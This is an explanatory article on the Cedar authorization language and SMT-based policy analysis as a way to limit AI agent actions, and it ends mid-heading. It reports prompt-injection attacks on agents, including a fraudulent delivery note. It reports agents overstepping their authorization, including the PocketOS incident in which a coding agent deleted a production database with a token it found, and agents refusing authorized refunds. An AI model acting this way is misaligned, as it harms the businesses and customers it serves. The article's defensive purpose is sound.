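# Cedar and other analyzable authorization languages for AI agent permissions

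## What is an authorization policy, and why would an AI agent need one?

Authorization means deciding whether an identified party may perform a given action on a given thing. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a problem every cloud application has to solve, from photo sharing to online banking. An authorization policy is one written rule that permits or forbids certain requests, and a policy set is all the rules applied together. Under default deny, a system refuses every request that no policy permits.

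Cedar is an open-source language for writing such policies. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, developed it so that people could understand a policy as soon as they read it and programs could prove facts about a whole set of policies. Since December 2025, AWS has also used Cedar to control AI agents, programs in which a large language model chooses actions and other software carries them out.

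### A shop with an agent

An online shop might give its customer-service agent tools to issue refunds, apply discounts, look up customers and send email. Such agents are already on the market. AWS's *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025) describes agents that look up orders, process refunds and update customer records with no person involved, and PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reports three further capabilities that AWS announced for its customer-service agents on November 30, 2026. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* also uses a retailer's agent as its example, and warns that the agent could refund more than the limit, discount products excluded from discounts, or look up one customer's data while serving another.

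Suppose Maria, a signed-in customer, wants a refund for an 80-dollar kettle, and the agent tries to issue it. This creates a request with four parts. The principal is whoever makes the request, here Maria, because the agent is acting in her session. The action is what the principal wants to do, here issue a refund. The resource is the thing acted on, here her order. The context is the circumstances, such as the amount, the date of the order and the time of the request. Systems differ in what they assign to each part. In AWS's examples, the resource is the gateway in front of the tools, and the refund amount is in the context.

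The policy engine is the program that evaluates the request against the policy set and returns a decision. The enforcement point is the part of the system that intercepts the request, sends it to the engine, and then allows or blocks it based on the decision. If the shop's only refund policy permits refunds under 500 dollars, the engine allows Maria's 80-dollar refund and denies a 600-dollar one because no policy permits it. The engine can't block requests itself, so even a shop with a correct policy set can lose money if its refund tool accepts calls that bypass the enforcement point.

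### Rules outside the application's code

Cutler and colleagues give three reasons not to write permission rules, such as the refund tool's 500-dollar limit, into a program's own code. They illustrate them with an imaginary to-do-list application. First, mistakes are easy to make. One function in the application uses four nested checks to deny access to a user who is not an administrator, not the list's owner, not among its readers and not among its editors. A programmer can easily leave out one "not", which gives the wrong people access. Mistakes of this kind account for four of the top 25 security weaknesses of 2023, according to a ranking that they cite. Second, an auditor has to read the program to find out who can do what. Third, changing a rule means changing the software, often in several places.

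Their remedy is to replace the nested checks with a single, unchanging call to a policy engine and to keep the policies in separate files. The shop's finance team can then raise the refund limit without anyone changing the refund tool. But the application must supply the engine with any information it needs about orders or customers, in the form that the policies expect.

Policy authors draw on three models of access control, all of which Cedar supports. Role-based access control grants permissions to a group or job, such as letting members of the shop's supervisor team issue any refund. Attribute-based access control tests properties of the people, things or circumstances involved. For example, a policy could allow a refund if the amount is under 500 dollars and the order is less than 90 days old. Relationship-based access control depends on a link between the principal and the particular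 resource, so a support worker may open a customer's record if she belongs to the team that looks after that customer. Roles alone are little use for controlling the shop agent, because an agent in the same role should be able to refund 80 dollars but not 8,000.

### How a model's text becomes a refund

A language model produces only text, but some of that text can be a tool call, a structured request to run an outside function with stated arguments. A surrounding program reads the call and runs the function. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for these exchanges. As Yan (2026) describes in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, an application connects to one or more MCP servers, sends a `tools/list` request to learn which tools they offer, and sends a `tools/call` request to run one. The set of tools can therefore change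 while the agent is working, and no central authority verifies that a tool's name and description match what it does. MCP also makes it convenient to check calls at a gateway, a server between the agent and its tools that can examine each call before forwarding it and so serve as the enforcement point.

One reason to check the agent's calls is prompt injection, in which text placed in an agent's input leads the model to follow an outsider's instructions. The shop's instructions, Maria's message and the records the agent looks up all reach the model as one stream of text, and models do not reliably separate commands from data. A fraudster could write in an order's delivery notes that the shop now refunds every order twice, and the agent might act on that note when it opens the record.

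Success rates for such attacks vary widely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an evaluation in which Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against coding agents. Without extra safeguards, the attacks succeeded in 19.03% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and in an average of 0.09% against Anthropic's latest Claude models. Anthropic commissioned the test and had an interest in the comparison, so the gap between the two companies deserves some caution. Even at the lower rate, a fraudster who tries many times could succeed.

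Agents also overstep with no attacker present. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, collected 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions and built 286 test tasks from them. Four models worked through the tasks in 6,864 runs. The limits were stated only in words, and nothing blocked a forbidden action. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs. They did so more often under ordinary pressures of the job than under malicious injected text (23.5% against 17.6%), and raising the reasoning effort setting barely changed the overall rate. The tasks came from known failures, so the everyday rate is probably much lower. By contrast, *DelegationBench* (2026) cites a study by Yang and colleagues in which models blocked unauthorized actions well but often refused authorized ones that looked risky. In the shop, this would mean that a customer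 who is owed a refund does not get it.

The shop could write "never refund more than 500 dollars" into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. The instruction would make a bad tool call less likely, but it could not rule one out, because the model also reads the fraudster's delivery notes. A check at the gateway runs after the model has produced the call and compares the refund amount with 500, so nothing in the conversation can affect the comparison. AWS distinguishes data the model cannot alter, such as a customer's tier from her login token, from data the model supplies, such as the refund amount, which the policy has to keep within bounds. AWS sells the gateway that does this, but the reasoning holds for any check outside the model. The check limits only the amount, so an undeserved refund of 80 dollars would still pass.

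### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. According to the founder, Jer Crane, whose account appears in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it wiped the data and the backups with a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* reports that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it encountered a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem with an API token, a kind of password for programs. The token was stored elsewhere in the system and nothing limited what it could do, according to The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*. Crane concluded, "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." Railway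 later recovered the data and now holds deletions for 48 hours before they become final.

A policy that let this agent delete only test data would have blocked the call if the call had passed through an enforcement point. A gateway in front of the agent's official tools might well have missed it, since the agent had found its token elsewhere. A check on Railway's side or a token with narrower permissions would have been safer. The system also needs to tell agents apart, because a policy cannot single out an agent without its own identity. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind as AWS CEO Matt Garman outlines* (2026) notes repeated "rogue agent" incidents during 2026 and describes a new AWS service that gives every agent a verifiable identity.

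### Fixed workflows and human approval

The shop has two other ways to limit what its agent does. One is a fixed workflow, in which programmers write out the steps in advance (find the order, check its age, pay the refund) and the model only interprets the customer's message and words the reply. The sequence is predictable, and AWS accepts that this works for well-understood tasks. But the shop gives up most of what it wanted from a model, because a customer with a broken kettle, a late parcel and a discount code that failed will probably fit none of the branches. The original risk also returns at any step that takes a value from the model, such as the refund amount.

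Having a human approve each action keeps the agent flexible and adds judgment that no written rule contains. Yan's study offers some support for this. In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task.

Some participants approved or refused each action individually, while others set standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. Case-by-case approval blocked more of the overreach, by 20.1 percentage points. However, participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through under the rules, which weakens the result as evidence against rules.

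Approving an agent's actions one by one takes attention, and people often approve without looking closely. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, one prompt in each session showed a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers caught it. The share who caught it fell from about 17% when it appeared early in a session to about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic uses these figures to support its own automated reviewer, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have taken more care. Still, the decline fits what AWS calls approval fatigue. Yan's participants faced at most 18 prompts, and a shop agent that handles thousands of conversations a day would produce far more. Policies can settle the routine cases and leave people few enough decisions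 to think about each one.

### What a solver can prove

People make mistakes when they write policies, and an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver can help. This program takes a logical formula whose unknowns can be numbers, strings, sets and similar data, and determines whether any values would make the formula true. If such values exist, it can produce an example.

AWS gives a refund policy whose author wanted to serve gold and platinum customers, up to 1,000 dollars, but wrote "and" where "or" belonged. As a formula, the condition for a refund is:

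`tier = "Gold" and tier = "Platinum" and amount ≤ 1000`

No customer's tier can have both values at once, so the solver finds that the formula has no solution, which proves that the policy never permits a refund. Testing could only have suggested this, because even after a thousand refusals the next request might be permitted. The same method works for other rules. We translate "some request breaks this rule" into a formula, and if the solver finds that it has no solution, the rule holds for every possible request.

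How much to trust such an answer depends on the analysis around the solver. An analysis is sound if every guarantee it reports holds, and complete if every problem it reports is real. A class of questions is decidable if some procedure always finishes with the correct yes or no, though it may take a long time.

These properties are hard to combine, as an example adapted from Cutler and colleagues shows. Suppose a policy applies only if the refunds team belongs to the support team and the support team belongs to the refunds team. Cedar rules out circular membership, so the policy can never apply. If the translation into formulas omits that ban, the solver can return a solution with circular membership and raise a false alarm, which makes the analysis incomplete. Adding the ban as a statement about all teams would fix this, but general statements of that form make the encoding undecidable,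 so the solver may run out of time or return "unknown".

The same trade-off shapes the whole language. Cutler and colleagues want an authorization language to be expressive, fast, safe and analyzable, and they observe that the first goal conflicts with the other three. In a general-purpose language such as Python, the shop could write almost any rule, but no tool could reliably establish what all its rules together allow. Cedar leaves out loops and stored state for this reason. Yet the shop's owner may want to refuse a third refund in one week, which requires a record of earlier requests, or to refuse customers whose complaints seem dishonest, which requires judgment that is hard to express as a formula. Letting a language express more rules like these reduces what a solver can prove about its policies.

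## How does Cedar decide whether a request is allowed?

AWS released Cedar as open-source software in May 2023. The company already had more than ten years of experience with Identity and Access Management (IAM), which controls access to its cloud services, and Cedar combines policies by the same basic rules as IAM, as AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* explains. On October 8, 2025, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts open-source projects independently of any one company, accepted Cedar into its Sandbox, the level for early-stage projects. Cedar's current users include Cloudflare and MongoDB, according to AWS's *Cedar Joins CNCF as a Sandbox Project*.

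### The parts of a policy

Suppose the shop wants to permit refunds under 500 dollars and to forbid refunds on orders more than 90 days old. In Cedar, it could write:

```
@id("small-refunds")
permit (
    principal is Customer,
    action == Action::"issueRefund",
    resource is Order
)
when { context.amount < 500 };

@id("old-orders")
forbid (
    principal,
    action == Action::"issueRefund",
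    resource
)
when {
    context.now.durationSince(resource.placedOn) > duration("90d")
};
```

The line that begins with `@` is an annotation, a label that does not influence the decision. The effect, either `permit` or `forbid`, comes below it.

The scope, in parentheses, limits which principals, actions and resources the policy applies to. In the scope, `==` matches one particular thing, `is` matches everything of one type, and `in` matches a group and everything inside it. A bare word such as `principal` matches anything.

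The conditions come last, and the policy applies only if every `when` condition is true and every `unless` condition is false. The shop could add `unless { principal in Team::"supervisors" }` to `old-orders` to exempt supervisors from it. A supervisor could then refund an old order only if some permit covered the request. A complete version of `small-refunds` would also require `resource.owner == principal`, so that Maria could not collect a refund on someone else's order. The amounts are in whole dollars because Cedar's ordinary numbers are 64-bit integers. A real shop would count in cents or use the decimal type, which allows four digits after the decimal point.

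Principals, resources and actions are all entities. An entity has a type and an identifier, as in `Customer::"maria"` or `Order::"1001"`, and can have attributes and parents. The order's attributes might be its owner and the date it was placed. An entity's parents are the groups it belongs to, and the `in` operator checks membership over any number of levels. If the shop's "gold" group is inside its "loyalty" group, a gold customer is in both.

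Cedar's developers advise against using names as identifiers, although their own examples use them for readability. If Maria closes her account and another customer later takes the identifier `maria`, that customer gets every permission that old policies still grant to `maria`. The shop can avoid this by using random identifiers and never reusing them.

A template is a policy with a gap in its scope for the principal, the resource or both. The shop could write one template that lets `?principal` look up customers in `?resource`, then fill in a worker and a sales region each time it hires someone. Cutler and colleagues allow these gaps only in the scope, so a template can't have a gap for a number such as a worker's refund limit. The shop would instead store the limit as an attribute of the worker and write a policy that compares `context.amount` with `principal.refundLimit`.

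Cedar's developers warn against having a program build policies by joining pieces of text. An attacker who controls one of the pieces could enter `principal, action, resource); //`. The two slashes turn the rest of the line into a comment, including any conditions, so the remaining policy permits everyone to do everything. A template takes an entity, not policy text, so the attacker cannot rewrite the rule around it.

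### The decision rule

The engine tests each policy against the request separately. It substitutes the request's values for `principal`, `action`, `resource` and `context`, and checks the scope first. If the scope does not match, the result is false. If it matches, the engine evaluates the conditions in order, and the result is true, false or an error. An error occurs, for example, when a condition compares a number with text. Cedar's design guarantees that scope checks never raise errors.

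Let S be the set of policies whose result is true. In the definition by Cutler and colleagues, the decision is:

`Allow if permits(S) ≠ ∅ and forbids(S) = ∅, otherwise Deny`

Cedar allows a request if at least one permit policy applies and no forbid policy does. The order of the policies never matters, because evaluating one policy cannot change the data or another policy's result. But many firewalls apply the first matching rule, so moving a rule can change what gets through.

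This makes a large policy set easier to read. The shop's owner can read `old-orders` by itself and know that no permit, present or future, can override it. Nobody can accidentally take away access by adding a permit or grant it by adding a forbid.

### Four refund requests

On October 1, 2026, the agent asks for four refunds. The lamp's order is missing the date because the shop imported it from older software.

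| Refund | `small-refunds` | `old-orders` | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle, 80 dollars, ordered September 1 | true | false | Allow |
| Coffee machine, 600 dollars, ordered September 1 | false | false | Deny |
| Toaster, 80 dollars, ordered May 1 | true | true | Deny |
| Lamp, 80 dollars, no order date | true | error | Allow |

The engine first checks the scope of `small-refunds` against the request to refund Maria's kettle. Maria is a customer, the action is `issueRefund` and the resource is an order, so the scope matches. The condition becomes `80 < 500`, which is true, so the policy applies. The scope of `old-orders` also matches, but its condition requires the order to be more than 90 days old. This order is 30 days old, so the policy does not apply. Cedar allows the refund because one permit policy applies and no forbid policy does.

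The coffee machine fails the 500-dollar test. Its order is recent, so `old-orders` does not apply either, and the engine denies the refund by default. The toaster passes the 500-dollar test, but its order is 153 days old, so the forbid overrides the permit.

Along with its decision, Cedar returns a list of the policies that determined it. The list is empty for the coffee machine denial and contains `old-orders` for the toaster denial. The shop could use this difference to send expensive refunds to staff and to tell customers with old orders that the return period has ended.

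For the lamp, `small-refunds` is true as before, but `old-orders` reads `resource.placedOn`, which this order does not have. Some languages would return an empty value here. Cutler and colleagues considered adding one to Cedar and decided against it, so reading a missing attribute raises an error. The engine skips `old-orders`, finds one permit and no forbid, and allows the refund, even if the lamp was bought three years ago.

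### Why Cedar skips a policy that raises an error

When Cedar skips a faulty permit policy, a customer may miss a refund and will probably complain, but the shop may not notice the safeguard it loses when Cedar skips a faulty forbid policy.

*Cedar: Avoiding the cracks* (2023), a One Cloud Please post by an engineer who works with the language, describes a forbid policy that should block connections to an administrators' endpoint unless `context.viaAdminNetwork` is true. For connections from elsewhere, the application omits the value instead of setting it to false. The forbid policy therefore raises an error for the connections it should block, and a general permit policy allows them.

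Cedar's developers faced the same danger in 2023, when they considered banning stray spaces inside entity names. Cedar's design records show that they decided not to apply the ban inside policies. A customer might already have a forbid policy containing such a space, and that policy would raise an error under the new rule. Cedar would then skip the policy, and the system "could fail open", meaning it could allow requests it should block.

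The developers considered denying any request for which a policy raises an error. They chose to skip the policy instead, because otherwise an application that worked well with 100 policies could start refusing every request when someone added one faulty policy. Skipping is still the only error-handling mode in Cedar 4.11.0.

The application can be stricter, because the response lists every policy that raised an error. The shop's enforcement point could refuse any refund if the response includes an error, even if the decision is Allow. One faulty policy could then stop every refund, which is the risk that worried the developers, but this is probably the better risk for a tool that pays out money. Staff would soon notice that refunds had stopped, whereas the shop could pay refunds on old orders for months before anyone noticed.

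### The schema and the validator

It is better to find the error before the policy goes into use. For this, the shop writes a schema, a declaration of the types of entities, their attributes and the form of each request:

```
entity Customer;
entity Order { owner: Customer, placedOn?: datetime };
action issueRefund appliesTo {
    principal: [Customer],
    resource: [Order],
    context: { amount: Long, now: datetime }
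};
```

The question mark makes `placedOn` optional. The validator, which checks policies against the schema, rejects `old-orders` because the policy reads `placedOn` without first checking that it exists.

For each action in the schema, the validator checks the policy against each possible combination of principal type and resource type. It also tracks what the policy has already tested. Suppose a forbid covers all actions and begins its condition with `resource is Order`. For customer lookups, the resource is a customer, so this test is false and the validator ignores the rest of the condition. Otherwise, it would report an error because customers have no order date. Similarly, once a policy has tested `resource has placedOn`, the validator treats the attribute as available in the part that follows.

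The obvious repair to `old-orders` is therefore to add that test:

```
when {
    resource has placedOn &&
    context.now.durationSince(resource.placedOn) > duration("90d")
};
```

Cedar evaluates the right side of `&&` only if the left side is true, so the lamp no longer causes an error and the validator accepts the policy. But the condition is now false for the lamp, so the forbid does not apply and the shop still pays the refund. This time the response does not even contain an error. A safer version reverses the condition:

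```
unless {
    resource has placedOn &&
    context.now.durationSince(resource.placedOn) <= duration("90d")
};
```

This forbids every refund unless the order has a date and the date is recent. The validator accepts both versions because neither can raise the missing-attribute error. The author has to decide what should happen to an undated order.

Alternatively, the shop could make the date compulsory by removing the question mark. The original policy would then pass validation, which relies on the application always supplying a date. If the application still sent the lamp's order without one, the forbid would raise an error and Cedar would skip it, as before. Cedar has functions that check requests and entity data against the schema, but the application has to call them. The shop should also validate its policies again whenever it changes the schema.

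The validator catches misspelled types, actions and attributes; comparisons between a number and text; and actions on the wrong kind of resource. It also warns about policies that can never apply and about text that could mislead a reader, such as a Cyrillic "a" among Latin letters. Validation is optional in Cedar itself. In Amazon Verified Permissions, AWS's managed service, customers can turn validation off or choose a strict mode, which prevents them from storing policies that fail.

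### What the soundness theorem covers

Cedar's developers used a proof assistant to prove that a policy that passes validation will evaluate to true or false, without errors such as a missing attribute or a mismatched type. The proof assumes that the request and the entity data conform to the schema, and that the data includes every entity the policy or the request mentions.

The full language has some exceptions. One is a reference to an entity missing from the data, since the validator cannot check in advance which entities the application will send. Another is a malformed date or network address that a policy builds from text at runtime, though the validator's default strict mode prevents this by accepting only text written into the policy itself.

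The remaining exception is integer overflow. Cedar raises an error when a sum is too large for 64 bits, and the validator does not check for this. This matters for an agent because the language model supplies some of the numbers. Suppose a forbid policy adds the refund amount to the shipping refund and compares the total with a limit. If the model supplied a large enough number, the addition would overflow and Cedar would skip the policy. Comparing each amount with its own limit cannot overflow because it requires no addition.

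The theorem also does not establish that a policy means what its author intended. If the shop typed 5000 instead of 500, the policy would still be valid. *Avoiding the cracks* has a subtler example:

```
if resource.owner == principal then true else false &&
resource.isRestricted == false
```

The author wanted to give owners access only to unrestricted resources. But Cedar parses everything after `else` as one expression, so owners get access even to restricted resources. Validation would not catch the mistake because every part has the correct type. Putting parentheses around the whole `if` expression fixes it.

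### What Cedar leaves out

The validator can give its guarantee partly because Cedar is a small language. It has no loops, and no user-defined functions that could call themselves, so every evaluation ends. According to AWS, evaluation usually takes O(n) steps, so doubling the size of the input roughly doubles the work. Certain set operations can raise this to O(n²), where doubling the size quadruples the work. Because there is no repetition to unroll, a policy also becomes a formula of limited size for the solver.

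Cedar has built-in set operations for some of the jobs that would otherwise need a loop. The shop can forbid refunds on gift cards and clearance goods with:

`resource.categories.containsAny(["gift card", "clearance"])`

But a policy can't go through an order and add up the prices. The application has to calculate the total and send it with the request.

Policies are also stateless, meaning they can't change attributes or store information about earlier requests. An engine can therefore evaluate many of them in parallel, and a solver can examine one request at a time without considering what might have happened before it. For a policy to refuse a third refund in a week, the application would have to count the refunds and send the number with the request, for example as `context.refundsThisWeek`.

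A policy also cannot read a file, query a database or contact another service. The engine therefore never waits for a slow network during a decision, and an auditor with the same policies, request and data can reproduce the result. Policies cannot read a clock either. In AWS's service for controlling agents, they receive the current time as `context.system.now`.

Cedar matches text patterns with the operator `like`, in which an asterisk stands for any run of characters. The shop can use it to let the agent send email only to addresses that match `*@shop.example`. Cedar doesn't support regular expressions, a more powerful pattern language that could also check that an order number has exactly eight digits. Some regular-expression engines take exponentially long on text that an attacker has designed to slow them down, and general patterns would probably make policies harder for a solver to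 analyze.

Cedar's designers consider whether each addition to the language would still allow policies to be analyzed. *Datetime Extension* (apg and khieta, 2024) proposed adding dates and times. Emina Torlak, one of Cedar's designers, agreed the same day that dates would be useful but wrote that the proposal was "out of bounds of what's analyzable". The project merged the extension about a month later. In Cedar's specification, a date is now a number of milliseconds, which a solver can handle like any other integer. Without the extension, the shop could not write its 90-day rule as it stands and would have to send the order's age as a plain number.

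### Fetching only the relevant policies

A large shop might store thousands of policies, many of them made for individual workers from templates. The engine does not need to evaluate them all, because the scope of a policy shows which principals and resources it could apply to. Choosing the relevant policies this way is called policy slicing.

Cutler and colleagues file each policy under a pair of entities, the one that its scope names for the principal and the one that it names for the resource. If the scope names no entity, they use the label Any. For a request with principal P and resource R, the engine looks up every pair in:

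`(ancestors of P ∪ {P, Any}) × (ancestors of R ∪ {R, Any})`

Suppose Maria is in two groups and her order is in one. There are four possibilities for the principal and three for the resource, so the engine makes 12 lookups, however many policies the shop has. The designers proved that slicing never leaves out a policy that could apply. In their tests with templates, it made decisions 10 to 18 times faster on average.

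The benefit of slicing depends on how people write their policies. `small-refunds` and `old-orders` both fall under (Any, Any), because the method uses named entities and ignores types such as `Customer`. The engine has to fetch both for every request, even a customer lookup. This adds little work for two policies, but a shop with thousands of such policies would gain nothing from slicing.

Slicing also relies on correct information about groups. Suppose the shop forbids refunds on anything in `Category::"final-sale"`, but the application omits the link between an order and that category. The engine won't fetch the forbid. Even if it did, the `in` test would be false, so the forbid wouldn't apply. Cedar would raise no error, and the shop would pay the refund.

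## What can be proved about a set of Cedar policies?

The validator checks each policy separately, so it accepts two policies that contradict each other. It also accepts a change to a discount rule that gives away more than the shop intended. Cedar Analysis can find both problems. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* presents two open-source tools. A symbolic compiler translates policies into logical formulas, and a command-line program uses an SMT solver on those formulas to compare policy sets or find errors within one.

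### From policies to a formula

The engine evaluates policies with the values of one request. The symbolic compiler translates the same policies but leaves those values unknown. Suppose the shop has `small-refunds`, which permits customers' refunds under 500 dollars, and this policy:

```
forbid (
    principal,
    action == Action::"issueRefund",
    resource in Category::"final-sale"
);
```

For this policy, the shop has extended its schema so that orders can belong to categories, and categories to larger categories.

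The compiler produces a separate formula for each combination of principal type, action and resource type that the schema allows. For example, when the principal is a customer, the action is `issueRefund` and the resource is an order, the policies' checks on type and action are always true, so the compiler leaves them out of the formula.

The compiler then replaces the request with unknowns. The principal is some customer `c`, the resource is some order `o`, and the refund amount is some 64-bit number `a`. The entity data are also unknown, so instead of looking up an order's attributes and groups as the engine would, the compiler declares functions that map any order to its attributes and to its ancestors. The solver can choose any results of the right type for these functions, and an optional attribute such as the order date may have no value. One formula therefore covers every refund request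 and every set of shop records that fit the schema.

Next, the compiler translates each expression in the conditions into one term of the formula, as Cutler and colleagues describe. `context.amount < 500` becomes `a < 500`, and `resource in Category::"final-sale"` becomes the statement that the final-sale category is among the ancestors of `o`. If an expression raises an error, its term has the result `none`. For example, if a policy adds two numbers whose sum does not fit in 64 bits, the sum is `none`, and so is any comparison that uses it.

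The last component, which Cedar's specification calls the symbolic authorizer, combines all the policies into a single true-or-false term. As Torlak explains in *SymCert* (2026), this term is true exactly when Cedar's decision rule would allow the request. A forbid whose result is `none` blocks nothing, which matches the engine's habit of skipping faulty policies. For the shop's two policies, the term is:

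`allowed = (a < 500) and not (final-sale ∈ ancestors(o))`

To check whether these policies deny every refund, the shop uses the solver to search for a refund they allow, passing it `allowed` unchanged. The solver might return an amount of 80 and an order in no category. The analysis turns this into a counterexample, a concrete request with its entity data, which a developer can read or run through the engine.

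### Handling groups inside groups

The formula also has to rule out circular groups without using a general ban, which would make the encoding undecidable. No real group is its own ancestor, and any order in a category is also in every larger category that contains that category.

Cutler and colleagues state these rules only for the entities that the policies can reach. The compiler collects every expression in the policies that refers to an entity, and calls the collection the footprint. For the final-sale policy, the footprint that matters is `resource` and `Category::"final-sale"`, which gives two statements:

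```
final-sale ∉ ancestors(final-sale)

if final-sale ∈ ancestors(o),
then ancestors(final-sale) ⊆ ancestors(o)
```

The compiler needs no statement to stop an order from containing itself, because the schema does not let orders belong to orders.

These statements mention particular entities and contain no "for all" quantifiers. The rest of the formula uses only functions, 64-bit numbers, text, records and finite sets, in forms that a solver can always decide given enough time, so the encoding is decidable.

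The analysis is also sound, meaning that if the solver finds no solution, no request that fits the schema breaks the property. This holds because the compiled policies give the same result as the engine on every input, and every real hierarchy satisfies the two statements, so adding them can't rule out a real violation.

Completeness is harder to establish because the solver can still assign impossible groups to entities outside the footprint. In Torlak's example of an online learning platform, the solver's answer includes a category called "All" that is inside itself. The analysis repairs such an answer by keeping the groups assigned to entities in the footprint and removing all groups from every other entity. The decision stays the same because evaluating the policies never involves checking the removed groups.

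The solver's answer also describes infinitely many possible orders and customers, whereas a real system has a finite number, so the analysis keeps only the entities that appear in the policies, the request or the data chosen for them. This leaves a valid request with valid data, so the engine would really have every problem that the analysis reports. Torlak proved soundness and completeness with a proof assistant.

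### Questions that the solver can answer

In the table below, `x` is any request together with its entity data. For a policy `p`, `p(x)` means the policy applies to `x`. For a policy set `S`, `S(x)` means the set allows `x`. Each property holds if the formula beside it has no solution.

| Property | Formula |
|---|---|
| Policy `p` never applies | `p(x)` |
| Policy `p` always applies | `not p(x)` |
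| Policy `p` never raises an error | `p(x) = none` |
| Permit `q` makes permit `p` redundant | `p(x) and not q(x)` |
| Forbid `f` fully overrides permit `p` | `p(x) and not f(x)` |
| Set `S` denies everything | `S(x)` |
| Set `S` allows everything | `not S(x)` |
| Sets `S` and `T` are equivalent | `S(x) ≠ T(x)` |
| Set `T` allows everything that `S` allows | `S(x) and not T(x)` |
| Sets `S` and `T` never allow the same request | `S(x) and T(x)` |

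The refund permit that required a customer to be both gold and platinum is an example of a policy that never applies. AWS also gives a discount permit that always applies. It allows the discount if the order quantity is at least 100, the quantity is below 100, or the customer is platinum. Every quantity meets one of the first two conditions, so every customer gets the discount.

The error check finds the integer overflow that the validator does not catch. For the `forbid` policy that adds the refund amount to the shipping refund, the solver could return a refund amount of 9,223,372,036,854,775,807, the largest signed 64-bit integer, and a shipping refund of 1.

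Checks on single policies and checks on policy sets can give different answers about the same forbid. Suppose the shop rewrites `old-orders` and accidentally changes 90 days to 900. An employee puts each version in its own file and checks whether the two policy sets are equivalent. The solver reports that they are, because a set containing only a forbid denies every request. Cedar's specification therefore includes a separate check of whether two policies apply to the same requests. That check would return a counterexample, such as an order that is 200 days old. The employee could also compare the complete policy sets, including their permits.

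Forbids can also override a permit together when none of them does so alone. For example, if one forbid blocks refunds under 50 dollars and another blocks the rest, a refund permit has no effect. The shop can detect this by putting the permit and all the forbids in one set and checking whether that set denies everything.

### A refund permit with no effect

AWS gives a pair of policies that pass validation but conflict. In simplified form, with the customer's tier as an attribute, they are:

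```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issueRefund", resource)
when {
    principal.tier == "Gold" && context.amount < 100
};

forbid (principal, action == Action::"issueRefund", resource)
when {
    ["Gold", "Platinum"].contains(principal.tier) &&
    context.amount < 500
};
```

Let `t` be the tier and `a` the amount. The permit has an effect only if some request satisfies its condition without also satisfying the forbid's condition:

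```
t = "Gold" and a < 100
and not ((t = "Gold" or t = "Platinum") and a < 500)
```

A request avoids the forbid only if its amount is at least 500 or its tier is something other than gold or platinum. The permit requires a gold tier and an amount below 100, so no request can match the permit and avoid the forbid. The formula therefore has no solution, and the forbid overrides the permit completely.

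If the shop has no other refund permit, the agent can't refund anything, because the forbid policy blocks gold customers' small refunds and Cedar denies all other refunds by default. AWS's service for agents rejects attempts to attach conflicting policies like these to a gateway and returns a description of the problem.

The shop probably meant to forbid refunds over 500 dollars and typed `<` instead of `>`. With `>`, the permit allows an 80-dollar refund for a gold customer, and the forbid doesn't block it. The forbid then blocks nothing that the permit allows, but it could still protect against a more generous permit that someone adds later.

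The override check would miss a slightly different mistake. Suppose the shop kept the faulty forbid and raised the permit's limit from 100 dollars to 600. The solver would find a solution at 550 dollars, so the permit would no longer count as fully overridden. The agent could refund 550 dollars to a gold customer but not 80. To find this error, someone would have to check a more specific property, such as whether the set allows every refund under 100 dollars for gold customers.

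### An extra condition that loosens a discount rule

AWS's other example concerns a permit for bulk discounts. It requires at least 50 items and originally excluded any order that contained limited-edition products. The shop adds a condition to the exclusion:

```
unless {
    context.productTypes.containsAny(["limited_edition"]) &&
    context.orderQuantity > 200
};
```

An additional condition looks like an additional restriction. But it is inside an `unless` clause, so it restricts the exception and widens the permission.

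Let `q` be the quantity, and let `L` mean that the order contains limited-edition products. The two versions are:

```
old = q ≥ 50 and not L
new = q ≥ 50 and not (L and q > 200)
```

Comparing the two versions takes two checks. The first is whether the new version denies anything the old one allowed. The formula `old and not new` has no solution, because it requires `not L` for the old version to allow a request and `L` for the new one to deny it, so nobody loses a discount.

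The new version allows limited-edition orders of 50 to 200 items, all of which the old version denied. Any order that satisfies `new and not old` has at least 50 items, so the old version could only have denied it because `L` was true. When `L` is true, the new version allows the order only if `q` is at most 200. AWS's counterexample is an order of 73 items.

| Order | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
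| 30 limited-edition items | Deny | Deny |
| 73 limited-edition items | Deny | Allow |
| 250 limited-edition items | Deny | Deny |
| 73 ordinary items | Allow | Allow |

Cedar Analysis reports the discount action as "More permissive" and the refund action, whose policy did not change, as "Equivalent". The other possible results are "Less permissive" and "Incomparable", where "Incomparable" means that each set allows something the other denies. These labels give the direction of a change but not its size. If the shop had deleted the whole `unless` clause, the discount action would still be "More permissive". The counterexample helps, but it is only one order, so we had to work out the range from 50 to 200 by hand.

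Rewriting policies to make them clearer can remove permissions. In an example from AWS, a photo-sharing application has one policy that lets people view their own photos and anyone's public image files. A developer splits it into a permit for owners, a permit for image files and a forbid for private photos. Comparing the two versions shows that the new set is less permissive, because the forbid also prevents owners from seeing their own private photos. Moving the privacy test into an `unless` clause on the image permit makes the new set equivalent to the original.

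### Checking a rule of the shop's own

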